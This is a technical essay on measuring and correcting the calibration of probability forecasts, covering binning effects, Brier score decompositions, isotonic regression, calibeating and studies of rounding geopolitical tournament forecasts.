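The sum has one term for each value, so the expected REL grows with the number of bins. If calibrated forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p(1 − p) averages one sixth, and the expected REL for N forecasts in K bins is K/(6N). For 100 forecasts, that is 0.008 with five bins, 0.017 with ten and 0.033 with twenty.

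Fewer bins therefore make a forecaster look better calibrated, both because errors in opposite directions cancel, which hides real miscalibration, and because chance errors average out, which removes false miscalibration. The chart doesn't show which has happened. Comparing the REL of two forecasters is also unfair if one has a longer record or uses fewer values.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) show in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* that these charts can be very sensitive to the choice of bins. For 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016, charts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different, and the ten-bin chart had a sharp spike caused by a sparsely filled bin. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because the same forecast value often occurs many times and a bin edge can fall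 on it. The instability can persist even in large records.

A chart is easier to judge if it shows how far the points could stray by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues adapt a method from Bröcker and Smith to show this. They assume the forecasts are calibrated, simulate outcomes with those probabilities and redraw the chart many times. The middle 90% of the simulated charts forms a band around the diagonal. About one point in ten will fall outside it even if the forecaster is calibrated, so a single stray point is weak evidence of miscalibration. The simulation also treats events as independent, so the bands should be wider if many questions depend on the same election or storm.

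### Correcting for chance

Chance distorts the other parts of the score too. The table gives the averages for many records of the calibrated forecaster with ten values.

| | True value | Expected in a record of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| REL | 0 | 0.0168 |
| RES | 0.0825 | 0.0976 |
| UNC | 0.2500 | 0.2483 |
| Brier score | 0.1675 | 0.1675 |

Chance variation in the event rates makes the groups look more different than they are, so RES is too high. The errors cancel in the total, so the Brier score itself is unbiased.

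Bröcker warns in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2012) that the usual decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. Judging by her record, this forecaster could improve from 0.1675 to about 0.151 by replacing each value with its observed event rate. But her expected score on new events would then be about 0.184, because she would have replaced correct probabilities with noisy ones.

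Ferro and Fricker (2012) show that the decomposition overestimates REL, underestimates UNC, and can overestimate or underestimate RES. They prove that no decomposition can be unbiased, and propose one with smaller biases. Its main step subtracts an estimate of the part of each squared gap due to chance, r(1 − r)/(n − 1). For the forecaster who said 10% and 70%, this lowers REL from 0.0100 to 0.0059, so chance could account for about two fifths of her apparent miscalibration. Her RES falls from 0.0384 to 0.0368 and UNC rises from 0.2464 to 0.2489, so her Brier score stays at 0.2180.

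The correction can't be computed for a bin with one forecast, because n − 1 is zero. If the event rates happen to match the forecasts unusually well, the corrected REL is negative, even though REL is meant to be an average of squares. The correction also can't recover errors that cancelled inside a wide bin. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* points out that analysts of forecasting tournaments often have to round the raw forecasts before they can use Murphy's formula, and that the formula then gives biased estimates.

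### Letting the outcomes choose the bins

The CORP method of Dimitriadis and colleagues chooses its bins by isotonic regression, which fits the event rates as closely as possible without ever giving a higher forecast a lower rate. The algorithm starts with one group per forecast value. When a group has a lower event rate than the group below it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined rate. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the forecast rises.

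Suppose a forecaster says 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% ten times each, and 1, 4, 2 and 5 of the events happen. The observed rate falls from 40% to 20% between the second and third groups, so the algorithm merges them and gives both their combined rate of 30%. The recalibrated forecasts are 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%.

Siegert's method then gives two terms, miscalibration and discrimination, which equal REL and RES if the event rates rise with the forecasts. Here the event rates dip, which the method treats as noise, so miscalibration is 0.010 instead of the REL of 0.015, and discrimination is 0.020 instead of the RES of 0.025.

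Isotonic regression also detects most of the miscalibration that the 10–20% bin hid. It merges the 12% and 18% forecasts at 15%, as the bin did, but it compares the score of 15% with that of her original forecasts, a difference of 0.0027. It misses the other 0.0009 of REL because it doesn't allow the event rate to fall as her forecasts rise. That restriction is usually sensible, since most analysts would dismiss a falling event rate as an accident.

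For the Niamey forecasts, UNC was 0.244 and the method gave these results:

| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model, 52 runs | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| European model, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The European model did worse than a constant base-rate forecast, but it separated wet days from dry ones better than past frequencies did. The algorithm put all the model's forecasts from 17% to 38% into one bin, where it rained on 12.5% of days, and all those from 40% to 81% into another, where it rained on 48%. Over 92 days, differences between forecasts within either bin gave no dependable information about rain.

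In simulations, isotonic regression estimated the true event rates more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins at every sample size. It was also more accurate than equal-count bins whose number grew with the record. The exception was a forecaster whose event rates hardly rose with her forecasts, for whom a very small number of bins did slightly better. With a fixed number of bins, the estimates generally don't converge to the true event rates however long the record gets. Prati and Johari also suggest isotonic regression for records in which every forecast is different.

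However, isotonic regression doesn't remove the effect of chance. Its measure of miscalibration can't be negative, so it averages above zero even for a calibrated forecaster, and the chart still needs its bands.

### How many bins for a repair?

Binning can also correct miscalibrated forecasts if each bin's label is the past event rate for forecasts in that bin, as in histogram binning. Using more bins preserves more of the forecaster's distinctions, but each label is estimated from fewer outcomes.

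Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, analyse this trade-off for bins that hold equal numbers of past forecasts. They measure the average squared distance between a forecast's new label and its true event rate, which is how much worse the Brier score is than it would be after perfect recalibration. This average is exactly the sum of the error in the labels and the "sharpness risk", their term for the resolution lost by merging forecasts.

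With B bins and n past forecasts, the label error is provably at most of order B/n with high probability, apart from a logarithmic factor. The lost resolution is at most of order 1/B². The proof assumes that event rates never fall as forecasts rise and don't jump sharply between neighbouring forecasts. If they can jump, the guarantee for lost resolution weakens to 2/B. The best number of bins balances B/n against 1/B², so it is proportional to the cube root of n.

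The calculation is simple for a calibrated forecaster who uses all values equally often. Each label is an average of n/B outcomes, so its squared error averages about B/(6n). The merging loss is 1/(12B²), as before. Together,

cost ≈ B/(6n) + 1/(12B²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives B³ = n, so in this case the best number of bins is exactly the cube root of n. With 1,000 past forecasts, that is ten bins.

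| Bins | Label error | Lost resolution | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 15 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |

Using seven or fifteen bins instead of ten raises the total loss by only 0.0004, so the exact number isn't critical. Sun and colleagues found a similarly flat optimum in their simulations. Doubling the number of bins requires eight times as many past forecasts, so a record of 125 forecasts supports five bins and a record of 8,000 supports twenty. The lowest total loss is 0.0100 for the shorter record and 0.0006 for the longer one.

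The theorem is a much better guide to how the number of bins should grow than to the size of the loss. For 1,000 forecasts in ten bins, its upper limit on the loss at 90% confidence is about 0.11, roughly 45 times the loss in the table. However, simulations by Sun and colleagues support the growth rates. They tested a strongly underconfident forecaster, whose log-odds were a quarter of what they should have been. The label error grew almost in proportion to B/n, and the lost resolution fell as B to the power −1.75, close to the predicted −2.

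Histogram binning helps only if the original REL is greater than the total loss it causes, here 0.0025. With 1,000 forecasts in ten bins, chance error adds about 0.0017 to the observed REL, so a forecaster should look for an observed REL of at least 0.0042 before using this repair.

Crude bins are useful mainly when miscalibration is severe. The overconfident forecaster with a slope of 0.8 has a REL of 0.0033. Ten bins based on 1,000 past forecasts would improve her score by only 0.0008, less than the 0.0025 from moving every forecast a tenth of the way towards 50%. If her slope were 0.4, her REL would be 0.03, and even two bins based on 100 past forecasts would improve her score by about 0.022.

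A short record causes a problem for forecasts near 0%. If a forecaster has used a calibrated 3% only twenty times, there is a 54% chance that none of the events happened, and histogram binning would then change 3% to 0%. This hardly affects the Brier score, but the logarithmic score becomes infinite if an event given 0% later happens.

The record may also come from a period with a different base rate. Sun and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the old labels instead of discarding them. Their method multiplies each label's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, so if the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, a label of 80% becomes 31%. They tested it with 1,000 old cases and only 100 new ones. The loss was 0.019 with the unadjusted old labels and 0.0034 with the adjusted ones. Fresh labels from the new cases alone gave a loss of 0.051, nearly all of it lost resolution, because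 100 cases supported only about five bins. The adjustment is valid only if the frequency of events is all that has changed, and events and non-events still look the same to the forecaster.

### Smooth corrections

A smooth curve that maps forecasts to event rates corrects calibration without merging forecasts. If the curve always rises, different forecasts stay different, so resolution is unchanged.

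Fitting a straight line requires estimating only two numbers, while histogram binning requires one for each bin. For the forecaster with a slope of 0.8, the error from fitting the line to n past forecasts adds about 0.35/n to her Brier score. The line therefore starts to lower her score after a little over 100 past forecasts, while histogram binning needs about 600. With 1,000 past forecasts, the line lowers her score by about 0.0030.

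The fitted curve may have the wrong shape. A line would miss nearly all the miscalibration of the forecaster who added random digits to five true probabilities, whereas isotonic regression could find her five groups from a long enough record. Sun and colleagues make the same comparison for scaling binning, which cuts a fitted curve into steps. If the true event rates follow the chosen type of curve, the excess error shrinks roughly as 1/n, faster than the n^(−2/3) of plain binning. If they don't, part of the error remains however long the record is.

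### Trading calibration for boldness

Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use a smooth correction to make forecasts more spread out. They draw a line in log-odds:

new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + log δ

A γ above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1, and δ shifts them all up or down. The method calculates a probability that the adjusted forecasts are calibrated by comparing them with the best-fitting correction. The user sets a minimum for this probability, such as 95%, and the method finds the γ and δ that meet it and give the adjusted forecasts the largest standard deviation.

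The test used FiveThirtyEight's predictions for 868 ice hockey games in the 2020–21 season, 53% of which the home team won. It compared them with a second set of randomly generated predictions.

| Predictions | Range | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, as issued | 26–78% | 0.236 |
| Best-fitting correction | 18–84% | 0.235 |
| Boldest at 95% calibration | 10–91% | 0.233 |
| Random, as issued | 26–77% | 0.267 |
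| Best-fitting correction | 51–56% | 0.249 |
| Boldest at 95% calibration | 43–64% | 0.251 |

The correction greatly widened the range of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and slightly improved their score. Guthrie and Franck report that REL was 0.002 before and after the correction, while RES rose from 0.015 to 0.018. But the correction never merges or reorders forecasts, so it can't change their true resolution. The apparent rise comes from the bins used to calculate RES, and the improvement in the score must be in calibration. Some of it may also be luck, because the correction was chosen and scored on the same 868 games.

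The 95% figure is more permissive than it sounds. With even prior odds, the method's probability of calibration is approximately

1 / (1 + L/n)

where L is how many times more likely the outcomes are under the best-fitting correction than under the forecasts being judged. For 868 games, a 95% threshold allows L to reach 46. A conventional likelihood-ratio test would reject calibration at that point, with a p-value of about 0.02. The threshold also lets the random predictions range from 43% to 64%, although they contain no information about the games.

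In simulations with large samples, moving from the best-fitting correction to the 95% version always worsened REL and left RES almost unchanged, as expected from the decomposition. A forecaster who cares about the Brier score should normally stop at the best-fitting correction. The 95% version is useful for seeing how extreme the forecasts could be without obviously contradicting the record.

### Calibeating

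Histogram binning estimates its labels from one group of events and applies them to another, so it relies on event rates staying the same. Foster and Hart remove this assumption with a procedure they call "calibeating", which updates the labels after every event. It replaces each forecast with the event rate on all earlier occasions when the forecaster announced the same value. If it has rained on 40% of the days when she said 70%, her next 70% becomes 40%.

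After t forecasts that use at most m different values, they prove that

new BS ≤ old BS − REL + m(ln t + 1)/t

In the long run, the new forecasts therefore beat the old ones by at least the old REL. This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an opponent chooses them to defeat the procedure. The proof compares each label with the final event rate for that value, which is known only at the end. On the i-th use of a value, relying on the earlier outcomes adds at most 1/i to the total squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically.

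Learning during the sequence adds a lot of error at first. For ten values and 1,000 forecasts, the last term in the guarantee is 0.079, far more than most forecasters could gain. The typical added error is smaller. A calibrated forecaster who used each of her ten values 100 times would worsen her average score by about 0.009, because the early labels rest on few outcomes. Someone whose values were all ten percentage points off, with an REL of 0.01, would have only a slightly better score after 1,000 forecasts. Foster and Hart show that a more complex formula can reduce the guaranteed error by a factor of two to four, but no procedure can make it shrink faster than (ln t)/t.

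The guarantee is also weaker than it seems if event rates drift. Suppose events forecast at 70% always happen in the first half of a record and 40% of the time in the second half. Over the whole record they happen 70% of the time, so REL is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement, even though the forecasts were 30 points off throughout.

The forecaster must also repeat her values. If she uses each number only twice, and the event happens only the second time, the procedure labels the second event 0% and is completely wrong. Someone who gives a different number for every event must first sort her forecasts into bins, which loses resolution.

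The new forecasts may not be calibrated. Foster and Hart have a second procedure that also guarantees calibration, up to a small error, but its forecasts must be partly random. Without randomness, an opponent who knew the procedure could always pick outcomes that made the forecasts miscalibrated.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask whether these guarantees hold under other proper scores. The calibration guarantee does, because for any bounded proper score the loss from miscalibration is at most a constant times the square root of REL. But a forecaster who beats another on the Brier score may lose on a different proper score, even when both are calibrated. In their example, one forecaster says 0%, 50% or 100% and the other says 20% or 80%. Lower scores are better, so the first wins on the Brier score, with 0.15 against 0.16, but loses on the spherical score, with 0.1757 against 0.1754.

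Using past event rates still works for every proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail for a score that jumps. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, and the score depends only on whether the forecast is on the correct side of 50%, with exactly 50% counting as a prediction that the event will happen. The past event rate is 50% before each 0 and just below 50% before each 1, so the procedure is wrong every time, while a constant forecast would be wrong half the time. A stronger version, which runs a separate calibration procedure for each value the original forecaster uses, works for all bounded proper scores.

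Two other papers reach similar results through online learning, which measures a method's "regret", or how much more it loses than the best constant forecast chosen in hindsight. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) proves that running a separate copy of any low-regret method for each forecast value produces a calibeating method. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) obtains guarantees for a family of scores at once, including the logarithmic score, which is unbounded and therefore not covered by Foster and Hart's general result.

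These procedures work even when the original forecast is not a number. Foster and Hart's theorem holds for a forecaster who says "a nice day", because the procedure uses the forecasts only to sort events into groups. An organisation that makes its analysts choose from seven phrases could therefore record how often the event happened after each phrase and publish that rate beside the phrase.

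## Rounding tests on geopolitical forecasts

An organisation that limits its analysts to seven phrases assumes that they can't usefully distinguish more than seven levels of probability. Friedman and colleagues tested that assumption on forecasts of world politics, a subject that many scholars and officials consider too complex for precise probabilities.

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers competed in forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the tournaments and set the questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Volunteers entered a numerical probability for each question online and could revise it until the question closed.

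The study covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year, it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters". *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study, counts superforecasters' results only from the years after their selection, so a lucky year that got them selected can't explain their good scores.

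### How the study measured the loss

Forecasters in the tournament gave numerical probabilities. Friedman and colleagues later replaced each one with the midpoint of its bin, moving forecasts that fell on an edge up or down at random. Their four scales imitate how intelligence reports express uncertainty. The two-bin scale represents verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true, and the three-bin scale represents low, moderate and high confidence. A scale with seven equal bins follows guidelines from the US National Intelligence Council, and one with seven unequal bins follows the 2015 scale from ODNI.

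All the forecasts on one question share an outcome, so the 888,328 forecasts provide much less evidence than forecasts of that many separate events would. The researchers therefore calculated one Brier score per question for each group of forecasters, averaged over people and days. They then rounded the forecasts, recalculated the score and recorded the percentage change. If a group's score rose from 0.16 to 0.20, the loss was 25%.

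The table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Mean Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | 2015 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
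| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The more accurate the group, the more rounding worsened its score. Untrained individuals' scores worsened by roughly as much as those of a calibrated forecaster who uses all probability values equally often. That forecaster's score would worsen by 12.5% with two bins, 5.6% with three and 1% with seven.

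Every loss from two or three bins was statistically significant. For all forecasters together, the mean loss from seven equal bins was not significant, but the smaller loss from the 2015 scale was. The 2015 scale has wider bins in the middle, so it made more forecasts slightly worse while avoiding some of the largest losses. In the draft, which used 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions, the 2015 scale worsened the score on 72% of questions, seven equal bins on 68%, and two and three bins on 86% each.

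### What a loss of 562% means

With two bins, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, which scores 0.0625 if it is on the correct side of 50% and 0.5625 if it isn't. Suppose superforecasters all say 5% and the event doesn't happen. Rounding worsens their score from 0.0025 to 0.0625, a loss of 2,400%. If they had all said 40%, rounding would have improved their score from 0.16 to 0.0625, a gain of 61%. A single easy question can therefore outweigh dozens of harder ones in the average, and superforecasters scored 0.032 or less on half of their questions.

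The 562% can't be applied to the superforecasters' average score of 0.093. That would raise it to 0.62, but no forecast of 25% or 75% can score worse than 0.5625. If superforecasters were calibrated, rounding to two bins could add at most 0.0625 to their average score, or 67%. With seven equal bins, it could add at most 0.0051, or 5.5%, although the mean percentage loss was 40.4%.

In the draft, rounding to two bins gave superforecasters an average loss of 80,756% on "lay-ups", defined as forecasts of 5% or less made within two weeks of a question's closing date. That average leaves out four questions on which every superforecaster had said 0%, because the loss would have been infinite.

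Lay-ups account for only part of the effect. When superforecasters' forecasts are rounded to two bins, excluding lay-ups reduces the draft's mean loss from 521% to 330%. For forecasts made at least 83 days ahead, the mean loss is 162% and the median is 63%. On the 2015 scale, the mean loss falls from 6.0% to 1.3% for those longer-range forecasts but remains statistically significant.

Averaging percentage changes also favours overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster says 5% for a hundred events and 20 of them happen. Rounding every forecast to 20% improves her average Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16. But on the 80 events that didn't happen, her score worsens by 1,500%, from 0.0025 to 0.04, while on the other 20 it improves by only 29%. The mean percentage change is therefore a worsening of about 1,194%, even though rounding made her forecasts perfectly calibrated.

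The median has the same problem, and so does the signed-rank test that Friedman and colleagues used to judge medians. This test ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the gains and losses. In the example it would show a significant loss, because there are 80 small losses and only 20 large gains. The draft presents the test's insensitivity to the choice of scoring rule as an advantage, but the same insensitivity means the test can favour dishonest forecasts.

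This bias is weaker in the tournament because each question's score is an average over many people, and usually some of them were wrong. According to the draft, its tests of the means compared Brier scores, not percentages. The evidence that rounding did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much harm it did.

### Two scales with seven bins

Superforecasters lost 40.4% on average with seven equal bins, but only 6.1% on the 2015 scale, which also has seven. (A table in Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, gives 10.4% instead of 40.4%. This is probably a misprint, since slides by Mellers, in *Returns to Precision*, agree with the original article.)

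The difference comes mainly from the labels near 0 and 100%. If a forecaster says 1% and the event doesn't happen, rounding to 7.1% on the equal scale multiplies her score by 51, while rounding to 3% on the 2015 scale multiplies it by nine. Both increases are tiny in absolute terms, so the gap between 40.4% and 6.1% exaggerates the practical advantage of the 2015 scale. The medians, 10.2% and 1.7%, also favor the 2015 scale and are less affected by a few near-perfect scores.

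The draft breaks down the results on the 2015 scale by probability range. Rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 9.9% on forecasts between 20% and 45%, where the bin is wide. But between 5% and 20%, it improved scores by 20% for all forecasters and 8% for superforecasters.

Disagreement among forecasters may explain part of this gain. Suppose four people say 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% about an event that doesn't happen. Their scores average 0.0188, but if all four forecasts become 12.5%, the average is 0.0156, which is 17% better. The differences between their forecasts carried no information about the outcome, because all four people forecast the same event. Rounding removes this disagreement along with any useful differences between questions.

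### Results across the probability scale

The published study also scored each part of the scale separately, using seven equal bins. It treats a 3% chance that something will happen as a 97% chance that it won't, so the results are the same at both ends. Medians are again in brackets, and negative numbers mean rounding improved the score.

| Forecasts | All, Brier | Superforecasters, Brier | All, logarithmic | Superforecasters, logarithmic |
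|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% and 86–100% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) | −1.1% (−7.5%) | 70.4% (55.0%) |
| 15–28% and 72–85% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) | 3.5% (3.7%) | 9.9% (9.4%) |
| 29–42% and 57–71% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) | 1.6% (1.7%) | 4.4% (3.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) | 0.9% (0.8%) | 1.2% (0.7%) |

Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale, including the middle. For all forecasters together, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the median question. It pulled those forecasts towards 50%, which helps overconfident forecasters. The mean change was still a loss, because the percentage loss was very large on questions where nearly everyone had been confident and right.

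The gain was larger under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers first changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. If someone forecast 0% and the event happened, her logarithmic loss was therefore 4.6, and rounding the forecast to 7.1% reduced it to 2.6. Elsewhere on the scale, the two scores gave similar results.

The results for extreme forecasts depend on how the researchers grouped them. The draft kept low and high forecasts separate and reported a median loss of 25% for forecasts between 0 and 14%. The published study pooled the two ends of the scale and reported a gain of 0.5%. The data sets also differ, but the grouping probably matters more. If an event doesn't happen, everyone who gave it a low probability was on the right side, and rounding worsens all but the highest of those forecasts. The confident mistakes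 are among the high forecasts, so pooling the two ends is a fairer test of whether forecasters were right to be so confident.

### Midpoints, averages and other caveats

Some of the losses could have come from labelling each bin with its midpoint. According to the draft, using each bin's average forecast instead reduced the losses for most groups but left them statistically significant. The draft gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from merging the forecasts and how much from the labels.

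The published article's description of this check is puzzling, because it suggests that each question had its own averages. Replacing forecasts with such averages could never have worsened the average score, as long as the averages and the scores weighted the forecasts in the same way. If two people say 5% and 15% about an event that doesn't happen, their scores average 0.0125, while the average forecast of 10% scores 0.0100. The average forecast also does better if the event happens. A test can show how much a fixed scale would worsen scores only if the labels stay the same from one question to another.

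The researchers did not randomly assign people to numerical and verbal scales. They argue that such an experiment would be hard to score, since nobody knows whether "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. Their method measures only the information lost by rounding a finished forecast, but a coarse scale might also change how people arrive at forecasts. The draft gives the example of an analyst who raises her estimate from 30% to 32% after a small piece of news. If she thinks only in phrases, she can't record that change, and she may still be using the same phrase after several such changes. Rounding her final number would not measure this loss.

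The forecasters were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. All the questions were about the future, whereas intelligence analysts often judge present facts, such as whether a country has a weapons programme. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be more useful for present facts, because there is less uncertainty about what might change, but they had no data to test this.

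### How many bins can a forecaster support?

To estimate how finely people could distinguish probabilities, the researchers rounded forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on. They defined the threshold of precision, B*, as the smallest number of bins at which the loss from rounding was no longer significant on the signed-rank test. If a forecaster's threshold is five, rounding to four bins causes a detectable loss but rounding to five does not.

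Superforecasters had an average threshold of 11.3 bins, with a standard deviation of 5.6. In the draft, the average for all individuals was 3.8. The published study also calculated a threshold for each of 375 questions, pooling everyone's forecasts. These thresholds averaged 6.1 bins, and 42% were above seven. On the other 58% of questions, rounding to seven equal bins caused no detectable loss.

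Skill strongly predicted an individual's threshold. People whose Brier scores were one standard deviation better had thresholds about 1.6 bins higher, after allowing for other differences. Training added 0.7 bins and teamwork 0.4. Education, numeracy and cognitive style made no significant difference. Neither did the share of a person's forecasts that weren't multiples of ten per cent, so using finer numbers was not in itself a sign that a forecaster could distinguish smaller differences in probability.

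The thresholds depend on the amount of data as well as on the forecaster. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people who answered more questions had higher thresholds partly because a larger sample makes smaller losses detectable. For the calibrated forecaster who uses all values equally often, rounding to K bins worsens the score by an average of 1/(12K²) per question. But the change has a standard deviation of about 0.24/K, because rounding sometimes moves a forecast towards the outcome and sometimes away from it. She needs about 50K² independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level.

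| Bins | Questions needed to detect the loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 |

In the draft, the average participant had answered 93 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with that many answers would probably not have enough data to show that two bins were too few. The threshold that the test could detect for her would grow with the square root of the number of questions she answered, even if her ability stayed the same.

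The signed-rank test can produce higher thresholds than this because it gives less weight to rare, large errors. It can also register overconfidence as precision, as with the forecaster who said 5%. A threshold of 11.3 is good evidence that superforecasters can make finer distinctions than most people, but it isn't a count of the probabilities they can tell apart.

The question thresholds have a similar limitation. In the draft, how much a question's forecasts varied and how far their average was from 50% together explained 61% of the variation in thresholds. Labels for region and topic explained very little more. These results support the researchers' view that precision isn't confined to certain subjects, but also suggest that the threshold partly measures how extreme the forecasts were.

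### Are the last digits empty?

In an earlier test, Mellers and other members of the project instead rounded forecasts to the nearest 0.05, 0.10 or 0.33 (*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, 2015). Rounding to 0.10 significantly worsened superforecasters' scores. Two comparison groups' scores worsened significantly only with rounding to 0.33.

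Mellers and colleagues later concluded that superforecasters could reliably make at least 12 distinctions, because the 11 multiples of 10% from 0 to 100% had not been enough. This figure is close to the average threshold of 11.3, but the methods behind the two numbers are not equivalent. Rounding to the nearest 10% leaves a forecast of 20% unchanged. With ten equal bins labelled by their midpoints, 20% lies on the boundary between two bins and becomes 15% or 25%. About half of all the tournament forecasts were multiples of 10%, so the bins changed many forecasts that ordinary rounding would have preserved.

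Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, wrote that rounding to the nearest 0.05 had reduced superforecasters' accuracy, and concluded that they "really were making use of all 101 numbers". He later added a correction saying that the right figure might be 0.10. Even if 0.05 were right, the loss would show only that 21 values were too few, not that forecasters needed 101.

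The digits between multiples of 0.05 can carry information. Suppose a calibrated forecaster uses every whole percentage equally often. The table shows how much rounding increases her Brier score, and that increase as a share of the superforecasters' average of 0.093.

| Rounded to the nearest | Added Brier score | Share of 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.9% |
| 0.33 | 0.0093 | 10% |

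Even if every digit of a forecaster's probabilities were informative, rounding them to the nearest 0.05 would barely change her score. A forecaster with a score of 0.093 would need over 11,000 independent questions to detect the loss reliably from her own record. Pooling many people's forecasts helps because their rounding errors partly cancel, but a few hundred questions are still too small a sample for such a small effect. A test is therefore likely to give a non-significant result whether or not the digits are informative.

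Precision also seems unlikely to stop at a fixed step. It is more plausible that every judgment contains some error, which shrinks with skill, than that people have a set number of evenly spaced probabilities in their heads and gain more as they improve. A forecaster who can't decide between 10% and 15%, but leans slightly towards 10%, can reasonably say 12%. The tournament results fit this account, since losses from rounding grew gradually as the scale got coarser and as the group got more skilled.

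A strict limit on precision also runs into a logical problem. Suppose events to which a forecaster assigns 5% happen as often as those he puts at 15%, and those at 15% happen as often as those at 25%. Then his 5% and 25% events also happen equally often. Larger differences between his forecasts can therefore be informative only if some smaller ones are too.

However, this doesn't show that the extra digits improve the score. Rounding worsens the score only if the event rate rises by at least half as much as the forecasts within each bin, which may not happen if the digits are noisy. Superforecasters' continued use of intermediate values is also weak evidence that those values are more than noise, because random variation of up to 2.5 points in either direction would add only about 0.0002 to their Brier score, too little for them to notice.

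One could test whether events forecast at 13% happen more often than events forecast at 12%. If the forecasts are calibrated, detecting that difference would take about 13,500 independent events at each value, and the published study covered only 380 questions. It would be more efficient to use forecasts from the whole scale and estimate how much the event rate rises with the part of each forecast that rounding removes. Even then, estimating this slope to within about ±0.5 would take over 7,000 independent events when rounding to the nearest 0.05.

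The evidence so far suggests that superforecasters' distinctions finer than ten percentage points contain some information. Distinctions finer than five points probably contain a little, but the tournament data can't establish how much. Under the Brier score, the possible loss from rounding to the nearest 0.05 is small. Rounding 0.4% to 0% is more serious under the logarithmic score, because the penalty is then infinite if the event happens.

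### Adding noise instead of rounding

In small samples, a forecaster's score can rise and fall erratically as the rounding steps get wider. If she says 75% and the event happens, rounding to 77% improves her score, but a slightly different step might have lowered her forecast instead. Very coarse rounding can also improve forecasts that are worse than chance, by moving them all towards 50%.

A proposed alternative converts each probability to log-odds, adds random noise, converts it back and calculates the logarithmic score. It repeats this many times and averages the scores, then increases the noise until the average gets noticeably worse. The less noise this takes, the more precise the forecasts are supposed to have been.

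Rounding can improve worse-than-chance forecasts, and critics of the method have pointed out that this isn't a flaw, because the distinctions those forecasts make are harmful. "Noticeably worse" has no meaning until someone chooses an acceptable loss. Adding noise to the log-odds doesn't worsen every forecast's Brier score. If someone says 95% and the event doesn't happen, moving her log-odds up or down by 1 at random improves her average score from 0.90 to 0.86.

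A more basic problem is that the expected loss added by the noise doesn't depend on whether the event happens. Let x be the log-odds of a forecast. The logarithmic loss is ln(1 + e^(−x)) if the event happens and ln(1 + e^x) if it doesn't, and the second minus the first is x. Adding noise with an average of zero to x leaves its average unchanged, so the expected loss rises by the same amount in both cases.

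For example, randomly raising or lowering the log-odds by 0.5 adds 0.031 to the expected loss for a forecast of 50% and 0.006 for a forecast of 5%, whatever the outcome. Reversing every outcome in a forecaster's record would ruin her score but not change the loss added by the noise. The method therefore measures where on the scale her forecasts lie, not whether their digits are informative. If the added loss is expressed as a percentage of her original score, it does depend on the outcomes, but only through that score.

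The same is true of the Brier score if the noise is added directly to the probabilities. Noise with variance v raises the expected score by exactly v, as long as the forecasts stay between 0 and 1, so a superforecaster's score would worsen by the same amount as that of someone who invents her last two digits.

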